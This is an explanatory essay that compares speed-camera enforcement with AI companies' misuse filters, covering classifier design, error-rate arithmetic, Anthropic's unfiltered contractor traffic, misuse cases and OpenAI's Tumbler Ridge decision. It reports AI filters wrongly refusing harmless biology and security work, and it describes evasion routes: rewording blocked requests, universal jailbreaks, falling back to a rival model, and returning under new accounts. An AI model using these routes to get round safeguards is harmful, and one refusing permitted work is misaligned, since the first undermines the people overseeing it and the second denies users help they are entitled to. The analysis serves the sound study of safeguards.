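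Owners in the same group also named another driver more often, but only when a mobile camera had caught the car. Mobile cameras may photograph a car from behind, which makes a false name hard to disprove, while fixed cameras photograph the driver's face. A false declaration is a crime in Queensland, but some people apparently took that risk to keep their license.

### Slack that authorities keep on purpose

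British authorities mostly warn drivers about speed cameras, although they could hide them. Under the national rules Tang describes, officials have to put up signs less than a kilometer before a camera. Since 2002 they have painted the cameras bright yellow, and drivers must be able to see them from 60 meters away, or 100 meters on faster roads. To get a camera, a site normally needed at least four (later three) fatal or serious collisions per kilometer in three years, and at least 20 percent of its drivers had to be speeding.

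Because drivers are warned about speed cameras in advance, an attentive driver can speed elsewhere for years without a ticket. Warning drivers makes sense if the aim is to slow them down at the most dangerous places, and it also reduces sudden braking. But drivers speed up again after passing the camera. Tang found that the benefits were concentrated within about 500 meters of a camera, with some signs of extra crashes beyond 1.5 kilometers. Cameras that measure a car's average speed between two points leave drivers much less opportunity to speed up again.

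Tolerance margins are also deliberate. British police guidance generally suggests a ticket only at 10 percent plus 2 miles an hour over the limit, which is 35 in a 30 zone. New York issues camera tickets only to drivers at least 11 miles an hour over. A margin allows for measurement error and concentrates fines on the fastest drivers, although people who know about it may treat it as the real limit. But many drivers don't know such details. A year after Queensland lowered the top of its mildest penalty band from 12 to 10 km/h over the limit, two-thirds of drivers surveyed couldn't identify the new band.

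Before the ban, Toronto's council considered limiting how many tickets an owner could get from one camera before the first notice arrived in the mail, according to a City of Toronto report. Someone who speeds past a new camera every morning could get several fines before learning about the camera, too late for those fines to change how they drove. The council also asked staff about running cameras only at certain or random times, according to another City of Toronto report. This would have made drivers unsure whether they would be caught, as police patrols do.

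Appeals leave some room for individual circumstances. In Oakville, owners could dispute a ticket through a screening process, which continued for tickets already issued when the cameras stopped, according to the town's *Oakville's Automated Speed Enforcement program ends due to Provincial legislation* (2025).

### Why cameras provoke so much anger

Ontario banned municipal speed cameras despite this slack. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras* (2025) announced the ban in September 2025 and quoted Premier Doug Ford calling the cameras a "cash grab". CP24's *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario* (2025) reported that the legislature passed the ban on October 30 by 69 votes to 41, after the government had limited debate. By then vandals had repeatedly cut down a camera on Toronto's Parkside Drive, according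 to Global News. The law does not affect red-light cameras, according to *The End of ASE* by AMCTO, an association of municipal managers.

Ford's accusation had some basis. Toronto used 31.2 million Canadian dollars in camera fines to pay for school crossing guards and another 3.9 million to pay for 18 traffic officers. If every driver had obeyed the limit, the city would have had to find that money elsewhere. A city that relies on fines in this way has less reason to welcome full compliance, even if it doesn't want people to speed.

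Not every camera program makes much money. Allsop (2010) calculated that in Britain in 2006–7, only £4 of each £60 penalty remained after the cost of running the cameras. Houston's cameras raised about $44 million in four years. Whether a program is a cash grab depends on its budget. A government can weaken the suspicion that it is one by returning the money or spending it on something that doesn't depend on continued income from fines.

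Most people in Ontario did not support the ban. Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025), an online poll of 853 adults taken about two weeks after the ban took effect, found that 49 percent thought it was the wrong move and 38 percent the right one. People who had voted for Ford's party approved by 60 to 28 percent, while most supporters of the two main opposition parties disapproved. Among age and sex groups, men over 54 were the most supportive, with 54 percent in favor. These subgroup figures are rough because the samples are small, but the poll suggests that a government can abolish cameras because its own voters dislike them, even without majority public support.

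In France, the anger began when the government lowered the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h in 2018. The government called this a safety measure, but many rural protesters saw it as a way to collect more fines, according to The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019). That winter, yellow vest protesters, who had first mobilized over fuel taxes, began attacking the cameras. The interior minister said they had vandalized almost 60 percent of the country's network, according to Mediapart's *Yellow vests knock out 60% of all speed cameras in France*. Between January 2017 and January 2021, vandals destroyed 1,663 cameras and badly damaged 1,948 more, according to the government's written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

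The consequences for safety are uncertain. In another answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government cited the French road safety observatory's estimate that 60 people would have lived if the cameras had kept working. Yet a third answer reported that 2019 was the least deadly year on record, with nine fewer deaths than 2018. Both can be true, because the lower speed limit may have saved lives while the loss of the cameras led to some deaths. By 2022 the damage had fallen to about its 2016 level, the government told the Assemblée nationale.

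Some opponents say cameras hurt poor people most. A flat fine takes a larger share of a small income, and poorer areas often have wide, fast roads that invite speeding. ProPublica found in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority Black and Hispanic zip codes got camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Streetsblog's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?* (2024) quotes a report arguing that cameras don't stop officers from profiling Black and brown drivers and only make it easier to fine many more people. Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues see cameras as a way to reduce unequal policing, as does Elizabeth Joh, but this works only if the police make fewer stops once the cameras are running. Fines that rise with income would solve part of the problem, and Gauriot and Wisniewska cite research finding that such fines strongly deterred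 extreme speeders.

### Devices that stop the driver

Ontario promised its towns $210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts and other road changes. Transportation Minister Prabmeet Sarkaria argued that a speed bump works "one hundred per cent of the time", and 53 percent of respondents in the Angus Reid poll chose such changes as a priority if cameras were removed. Drivers who resent a camera may accept a bump because it applies only in one place, doesn't lead to a fine and doesn't record their license plate.

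The public has been much less tolerant of prevention inside the car. In the early 1970s, US regulators wanted carmakers to install airbags or automatic belts, but temporarily accepted a cheaper alternative, an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Nearly every 1974-model car had one. Even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Rich recounts that people complained of "Big Brotherism", and in October 1974 Congress forbade the government to require the device.

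The interlock had partly worked. In a study published the following year, the researcher Leon Robertson found that nearly 60 percent of drivers in 1974 models were wearing a belt, compared with under 30 percent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. The other 40 percent or so had got around the interlock, for example by disconnecting it. States began passing ordinary seat-belt laws in 1984, and belt use is now above 90 percent. Although people could break these laws, they eventually achieved more than the hated interlock had, but this took decades, and many thousands of unbelted people died in the meantime.

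Alcohol detection may face a similar fight. Rich noted that *Time* had named a system that the US government and carmakers were developing one of the best inventions of 2011. It would measure a driver's alcohol level from ordinary breath or a touch of the finger. In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits driving. The final rule was due in November 2024, but by then the agency had published only an early request for comments. No new car in the United States has to have the technology yet, because the law gives manufacturers at least two years to comply after a final rule. Opponents in Congress call it a "kill switch", and the House of Representatives voted down their attempts to cut off its funding in 2023 and January 2026.

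Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to have intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs or a digital map to find the local limit. If the driver exceeds it, the car responds with a warning sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a gradual reduction in power, depending on the manufacturer's choice. The driver can always override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts. The EU allows this partly because the systems make mistakes. Its road test requires a car to identify the correct limit over only 90 percent of the distance, so a limiter with no override could hold a car at 50 km/h on a motorway.

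Governments have accepted firmer limits for trucks. The EU has required limiters on heavy trucks since the 1990s. Ontario banned speed cameras but still requires a form of perfect prevention, limiters that have capped most large trucks at 105 km/h since 2009. US regulators dropped a proposal for truck limiters in 2025. These devices cap a truck's top speed regardless of the local limit, so a truck can still speed past a school. No government seems to have required ordinary cars to have a limiter that follows the posted limit and can't be overridden.

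In the United States, courts and legislatures reserve strict prevention mostly for people who have already offended. A 2011 review for the Community Guide, a collection of public health evidence, found that ignition locks for convicted drunk drivers cut repeat arrests by a median of 67 percent while installed. After the locks were removed, the drivers offended about as often as others with similar records. The locks did not change the drivers' habits, roughly as critics of perfect prevention would expect, but they did reduce drunk driving for the months or years they were installed.

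Several places are now applying the same idea to speeding. The District of Columbia passed a law in 2024 that requires speed limiters for some reckless drivers. Virginia has allowed judges to order them since July 2026, and Washington state will require them for certain drivers with suspended licenses from 2029. Washington's law lets a driver exceed the limit three times a month, so the man taking his wife to the hospital could use one of these exceptions without asking permission. These laws apply only to people with a record, so they don't burden the innocent drivers whose complaints ended the seat-belt interlock.

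### Everyday crashes and rare catastrophes

A smaller share of an alcohol detector's blocks would be mistakes than a misuse filter's, because drunk drivers are more common among drivers than attackers are among people asking biology questions. Suppose Americans start their cars a billion times a day and one start in 2,000 is by someone over the legal limit. A device that stops 90 percent of these drivers and wrongly stops one sober driver in 10,000 would block 450,000 drunk drivers and about 100,000 sober ones each day, so more than four in five of those stopped would be drunk. With the earlier assumption of one attacker per million biology questions, a filter with the same error rates would block more than 100 harmless questions for each dangerous one. The filter's defenders can reply that refusing a question does less harm than stopping a car from starting, and that a drunk driver rarely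 kills more than a few people.

The kinds of slack that work on roads mostly fail against an attacker. A driver who slows down on seeing a yellow camera is complying with the law, but an attacker who knows which topics a filter covers can reword the question to get around it. Three overrides a month could be enough for someone who needs only a few answers. Appeals are the exception, since the answer can stay blocked while the appeal is decided.

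The ways drivers adapt to enforcement have closer parallels in AI use. A user who moves from a strict model to a lax one resembles the British driver who speeds up after the camera, and a banned user who opens an account in someone else's name resembles the Queensland owner who blames another driver. In all of these cases, the enforcer's figures improve while some of the danger moves elsewhere. AI companies do have one political advantage over cities with cameras. Since they collect no fines when they refuse a request, nobody can accuse them of using the filter to raise money.

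The largest difference is how quickly anyone can learn from mistakes. New York's researchers had 700,000 collisions to study, and estimates of how many crashes the city's cameras prevent still differ by a factor of two. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a filter halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 90 percent with no filter and 95 percent with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the filter worked, so companies have to judge their filters by staged attacks and near misses.

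## How well AI companies' misuse filters work

In staged attacks, the best misuse filters have stopped at least 95 percent of testers' dangerous requests while blocking less than 1 percent of ordinary traffic. On a very popular service, a filter that accurate could still raise a million false alarms a day, and a persistent attacker could still get past it. Companies can also fail to run their filters on some traffic. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology filters were not running on the work of about 50,000 contractors, and the company didn't notice.

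### From refusal training to account bans

Companies first train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. They reward it for refusing to help with a nerve agent and for answering harmless questions that look similar, since a model that refused all chemistry questions would be useless to chemistry students. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor, without refusing harmless ones more often. But the same training also teaches a model to be helpful, and people can exploit that with misleading requests.

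The next layer is the filters, which are usually smaller AI models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes how the company builds them. Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, about what the filters should allow and block. A language model then writes many example requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they block, and the company trains the filters on them. One filter reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. To change what the filters block, staff revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

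A filter can block a question without ending the conversation. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in 2026, passes blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about advanced biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately makes the filter broader than necessary. The filter blocks clearly harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either a medical or a military purpose. It also blocks questions that are very likely harmless but resemble the others, which Anthropic calls a safety margin.

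Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a user who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He used Claude to buy goods for Russian customers despite European trade controls. Each request, for a price quote or a list of suppliers, looked ordinary. Account review, which can end in a ban, is meant to catch such patterns.

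Reviewers need records to do this, so the layer that best handles patient attackers also stores the most data about everyone else. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company says it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Some business customers had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and they would lose that privacy protection.

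### Published error rates

*Constitutional Classifiers* directly compares the first two layers. Anthropic sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10,000 machine-written prompts meant to extract information about weapons. Refusal training alone stopped 14 percent of them, and adding the filters raised this to more than 95 percent. The filters also blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and made the model about 24 percent more expensive to run.

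A follow-up paper from January 2026, "Constitutional Classifiers++", reported a system that needs less computation and refuses fewer ordinary requests. A very lightweight filter reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. This cut computation about fortyfold compared with using a larger filter throughout, and the system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

When OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that its monitor would have blocked 98.7 percent of the unsafe conversations in a test, all but four of 309. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had collected the conversations over about 1,000 hours. OpenAI pointed out that the test didn't let anyone respond to a block by trying something else, as a real attacker would.

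Google publishes less about error rates. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports unsafe answers and unjustified refusals only as changes from an earlier model, so readers can't tell how often either occurs.

These numbers can't reliably rank the companies, because each company wrote its own test and chose what counted as dangerous, and a filter can look excellent against weak attacks. The false positive figures can also mislead because they average over all users. Most people never ask about viruses, so a filter could block every virologist in the world and still affect far less than 1 percent of traffic.

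*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its filters wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of school and college exam questions, and 26 percent of those from GPQA, which are written for people with graduate training. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance to attack, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry. Current filters are probably better than the 2025 versions, but they are likely to still wrongly block experts more often than other people, because experts' questions really are closer to the dangerous ones.

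*BioFirewall* (2026) reports more recent figures from August 2026, when its researchers had three Claude models screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless, and counted how often each model refused to engage.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

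Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8 but only slightly more toxins, and the difference in toxins could be due to chance. A stricter system may therefore inconvenience many more people without preventing noticeably more harm. These refusals come from one specialized task, though, and *BioFirewall* notes that refusing a sequence doesn't show that a model can identify it.

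### A billion exchanges a day

The rarity of dangerous requests matters even more on a very large service. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day and ten of them are dangerous, though nobody knows the real number. Its filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

The filter catches 9.5 dangerous exchanges on an average day and misses one every two days. It also flags about a million harmless exchanges a day, or 0.1 percent of almost a billion, so only about one flag in 105,000 is correct. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and a typical reviewer would go more than four years without seeing a real attacker.

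Further review changes this a great deal. In the table below, a slower, more thorough model checks only what the first filter flagged, and then a person checks what remains. Each of these two stages keeps 95 percent of the true cases that reach it and clears 99 percent of the false ones.

| Stages that must agree | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Dangerous exchanges flagged per day | Flags per true case | Dangerous exchanges missed per day |
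|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 105,000 | 0.5 |
| First filter and second model | 10,000 | 9.0 | 1,100 | 1.0 |
| Both, then a person | 100 | 8.6 | 13 | 1.4 |

About 100 reviewers could handle the 10,000 flags that remain after the second model. But each stage also misses some dangerous questions, so the company has to decide which stage blocks the answer. If it blocks as soon as the first filter flags a question, it turns away a million harmless questions a day and misses one dangerous one every two days. If it blocks only when the second model also flags the question, it turns away only 10,000 harmless questions a day but misses about one dangerous one a day. It could also use a different stage for each consequence, blocking an answer as soon as the first filter flags the question but banning an account only after a person has reviewed the case.

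The second model helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If one model wrongly flags a history essay because it contains the word "anthrax", the other may too. If the second model cleared only 80 percent of the false alarms instead of 99 percent, 200,000 would remain each day, and about one in 22,000 flags would be a true case.

A company can also make the first filter deliberately oversensitive. Suppose it flags 5 percent of all traffic, including 99.5 percent of the dangerous exchanges, and the second model confirms 97 percent of the flagged dangerous exchanges and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the flagged harmless ones. Together, they would miss about one dangerous exchange every three days and block 500,000 harmless ones a day, which is better than the single filter on both counts. This is roughly why the two-stage design of "Constitutional Classifiers++" can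 save money without being less safe.

Reviewing accounts instead of single messages improves the odds further for most people. Someone who asks 20 harmless questions, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, has about one chance in 900,000 of causing three alarms or more. An attacker who sends 20 dangerous requests will almost certainly cause at least three. But a virologist whose questions trip the filter 10 percent of the time has a 32 percent chance of causing three, so a rule that looks very safe for the public could put a third of a laboratory under review. (These figures treat each alarm as independent. In practice a person who keeps asking about one awkward topic will cause several at once.)

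### Many attempts

The 95 percent figure applies to a single request, but an attacker can send more than one. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
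|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A filter would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts to keep a person who tries 100 times to a 1 percent chance of getting a request through. Limiting the number of attempts is much easier. If a filter misses 1 percent of attempts and the company bans an account after five blocked requests, the account's owner has about a 5 percent chance of getting a request through, unless they come back under another name.

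Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks a question will probably block a slightly reworded version. An attacker who sends 100 near-copies therefore gets far fewer than 100 independent chances. But an attacker who learns from each failure has better odds than the table shows.

Getting one answer also doesn't give someone a weapon. If a project needs ten separate answers and each has a 5 percent chance of slipping through on the first try, the chance of getting all ten on the first try is about one in ten trillion. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question, removes this protection because someone who finds one can use it to get all ten answers. Anthropic therefore concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks.

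The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck on only one problem, in which case a single good answer could make the difference. Whether he is right depends on the attacker. Novices need help with almost everything, so the filter gets many chances to stop them. A defense designed around long conversations is weakest against trained scientists, who may need very little help.

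In February 2025, Anthropic had the public test a demonstration version of its filters by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one of them by using a universal jailbreak. Although few individuals succeeded, that success rate is high for a defense against catastrophe, since people can share what they find.

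Companies may also be poor judges of their own filters. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, and he doubts that even the institute finds nearly all of them.

### Eleven months without biology filters

The calculations so far assume the filter is running. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* disclosed that part of the company's traffic had no working biology filter for nearly a year.

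AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Together they generated about 133 million exchanges.

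The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the staff who review suspicious requests received no record. When a speed camera breaks, someone eventually notices that it has stopped producing tickets. A filter that stops recording is harder to notice, because a working filter also produces no records when it has nothing to report.

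Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even what it calls a CB-1 threat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use existing types of chemical or biological weapons. These are the people the filters most need to stop. Constantin reports a footnote in which Anthropic says such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

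Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 more came from deliberate testing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company found no worrying misuse in the remaining 62.

This is fairly reassuring. Anthropic reasons that real progress toward a weapon would take weeks of repeated use, which would probably have left more than one suspicious transcript. But the review flagged only about one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges. A filter that wrongly flags one exchange in 1,000 would have flagged 133,000. The review must have needed much stronger grounds to flag a transcript, which kept the list short enough for staff to read but made it easier to miss someone careful. The review also took place after the exchanges, so it could have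 discovered a plot but not prevented the model from helping.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is whether there are other gaps of the same kind. If someone claimed to have beaten the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead. Averages are misleading here, because a filter that covers 99 percent of traffic and catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests in it will catch 94 percent overall if attackers are spread evenly, but none if they all find the uncovered 1 percent.

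There was at least one other unintended opening. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, although Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the access. Other openings are intentional. Outside organizations test unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards because they need to see what the models can do. After incidents during such tests, Anthropic asked all of these organizations to commit to a set of precautions, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

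### What the filters caught in practice

The September 2026 threat report gives details of the five research cases mentioned earlier. Anthropic believes it is the first report in which any private company has shared evidence of possible misuse of its services for biological weapons. The report does not name the scientists, institutions or countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

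In May 2026 the biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers proposed altering the chikungunya virus, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to study how it could spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work can help with vaccine design, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as if they were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

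The filter blocked every exchange connected with these requests, but Anthropic still investigated. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The developer had set up the platform to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and the affected companies. The operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

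In this case the filter worked as intended and probably had little effect on the research. It blocked Claude from helping the scientists with some questions. Whether that mattered depends on how much better Claude's answers would have been than the competitor's, which Anthropic can't observe.

The filter achieved more in the second case, which shows that a filter can be useful without stopping anyone if it leaves people with a worse assistant. A researcher planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu virus adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models reliably blocked this subject, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

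The other three cases got through. One user had Opus 5 write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application concerned genes that help the viruses evade the immune system, and the filter allowed it because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Opus 5 also answers the biology questions that Fable 5 blocks, so the fallback model can do substantial scientific work. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the filter hardly interfered.

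Anthropic says this was by design. It built the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, but these were trained scientists working on new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter alone can't stop the bad uses while allowing the good ones, and that it will have to offer its best biology abilities only to users it has checked.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Even in this group, which the company had picked out as suspicious, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science.

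### Researchers on the wrong side of the filter

When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that some users would find them frustrating. Students asking about cells and patients asking about test results got a weaker model instead.

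In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. The reduction was so large partly because the first version of the filter was so broad. Anthropic expected the largest improvement for everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules stayed blocked, so by the company's account Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change therefore helped professionals in those fields least, although they stood to benefit most from an expert assistant.

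Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks questions about how venom harms people would also block a modern version of that project.

The company argues that blocking biology was better than holding back the whole model for further weeks or months until the filter was more precise. The block let programmers and lawyers use Fable 5 in the meantime. That seems a reasonable choice for a short period, but it gives the company less reason to improve the filter quickly, because most of its customers are already satisfied.

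Security researchers have a similar problem, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cyber requests to Fable 5.1 and said that the filters would still block some harmless uses, although fewer than at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most hacking tests without safeguards, but about the same with them. The filters therefore kept attackers, and presumably many defenders, from benefiting from the improvement. OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

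*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* complains that the less restricted Mythos 5 is still available by invitation only, while models like GLM 5.3, a Chinese model it considers equally capable, "roam free". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has broader filters. A security researcher without an invitation can therefore easily see the drawback of those filters.

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how likely a catastrophe is. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given well-resourced group tries to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that a successful weapon is used. For one group, the combined chance is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The report's overall range, from 1 in 20,000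 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, especially for accidental release.

Whether a filter is worth using can depend on which end of this range is right. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a filter halves its probability, and each wrongly blocked question costs its user $5, then at the top of Anthropic's range the filter could block 2 billion harmless questions a year before it did more harm than good. At the bottom, it could block only 5 million. The filter in the earlier example blocks 365 million, so it would do much more good than harm under the highest estimate but more harm than good under the lowest.

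### Holding a model back

A company can also keep a model from the public until its filters are ready. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 after tests showed a marked advance in hacking ability. It released the model to the general public, as Fable 5, only once the broader filters were in place.

A company comes closest to perfectly preventing public misuse of a model when it withholds the model from the public. But this also blocks every harmless user, so the false positive rate is 100%.

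The value of one company's delay depends partly on whether other companies release an equally capable model in the meantime. Outsiders can't easily check that a filter is ready, since there is no agreed standard for how good it must be. The 95 percent figure would be far too low for a model that could guide a novice through every step of causing a pandemic, and needlessly strict for one that provided no more information than a textbook.

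In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the law to require more outside checking and proposes rules for frontier AI that include risk assessments, testing and audits. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero", but says that good choices can make them very small.

### Models that no company can monitor

All of these layers except the first require the model to run on the company's own computers. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer sees no requests, keeps no records and has no accounts to ban. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy can alter the model.

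Open-weight models limit what any company's filter can achieve for society. If a filter stops 95 percent of the attackers who use the company's models, but half of all attackers use an open-weight model that is just as helpful, the filter stops fewer than half of all attackers. That share falls further as attackers learn which models have no filter. The filter matters most during the months when the company's model is ahead of the open-weight ones.

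Rivals can also narrow that lead through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba did this to Claude without permission, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic also found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning skill carries over. A biology filter gives almost no protection against this, since the exchanges used for training may be about programming.

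Developers of open-weight models can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models contained much less knowledge of the subject but were otherwise about as capable, and 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about it did not restore that knowledge. But the models could still use the information if someone supplied it with the question, and a model that reasons well enough may work some of it out. The developer also has to get the list of omissions right before release, because nobody can add a filter to a copy on someone else's computer. Anthropic could repair its contractor gap in April 2026 because the models were on its own servers.

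## When an AI company tells the police about a user

A company that runs a model on its own servers can learn that a particular user may be about to hurt someone. It can refuse to answer and close the account, but only the police can go to the person's home. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent content and did not tell the police. About eight months later, that user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

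### What happened

Before the attack, OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities", the company later said (The Star, *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman*, 2026). OpenAI decided that the case did not meet its criteria for a police referral, which required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Edelson PC, the families' American law firm, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). The user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

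On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had discussed calling the police. The company defended its threshold for referring users to the police, telling the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. According to iwirednews' *OpenAI says it will change ChatGPT safety protocols* (2026), it also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and work with mental health experts on difficult cases.

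In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Families of the victims rejected the apology and sued Altman and the company in California within days.

### What OpenAI admits and what the lawsuits allege

OpenAI admits that it flagged and banned the account, that it did not tell the police, and that the user opened another account. The plaintiffs have not yet proved their account of how the company made its decision.

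The plaintiffs allege that members of the safety team concluded that the user posed a credible and imminent threat and recommended calling the police, but that Altman and other leaders overruled them. If so, the staff believed the case met the company's own threshold. However, the complaint relies partly on the Journal's article, so the two are not independent evidence. CP24's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also say the ban meant little because OpenAI gave users clear instructions for opening new accounts. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* reports a further allegation that leaders feared one warning might set a precedent, obliging the company to report every user whom its staff caught planning violence.

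In September, 30 more people sued OpenAI, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the company for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit on September 21. It argues that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI replied with a short statement of sympathy that did not address the allegations.

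Nobody knows whether a call would have been enough. Canadian police can ask a court for permission to seize guns from someone they have good reason to think is dangerous, but they might have talked to her, found nothing to act on and left.

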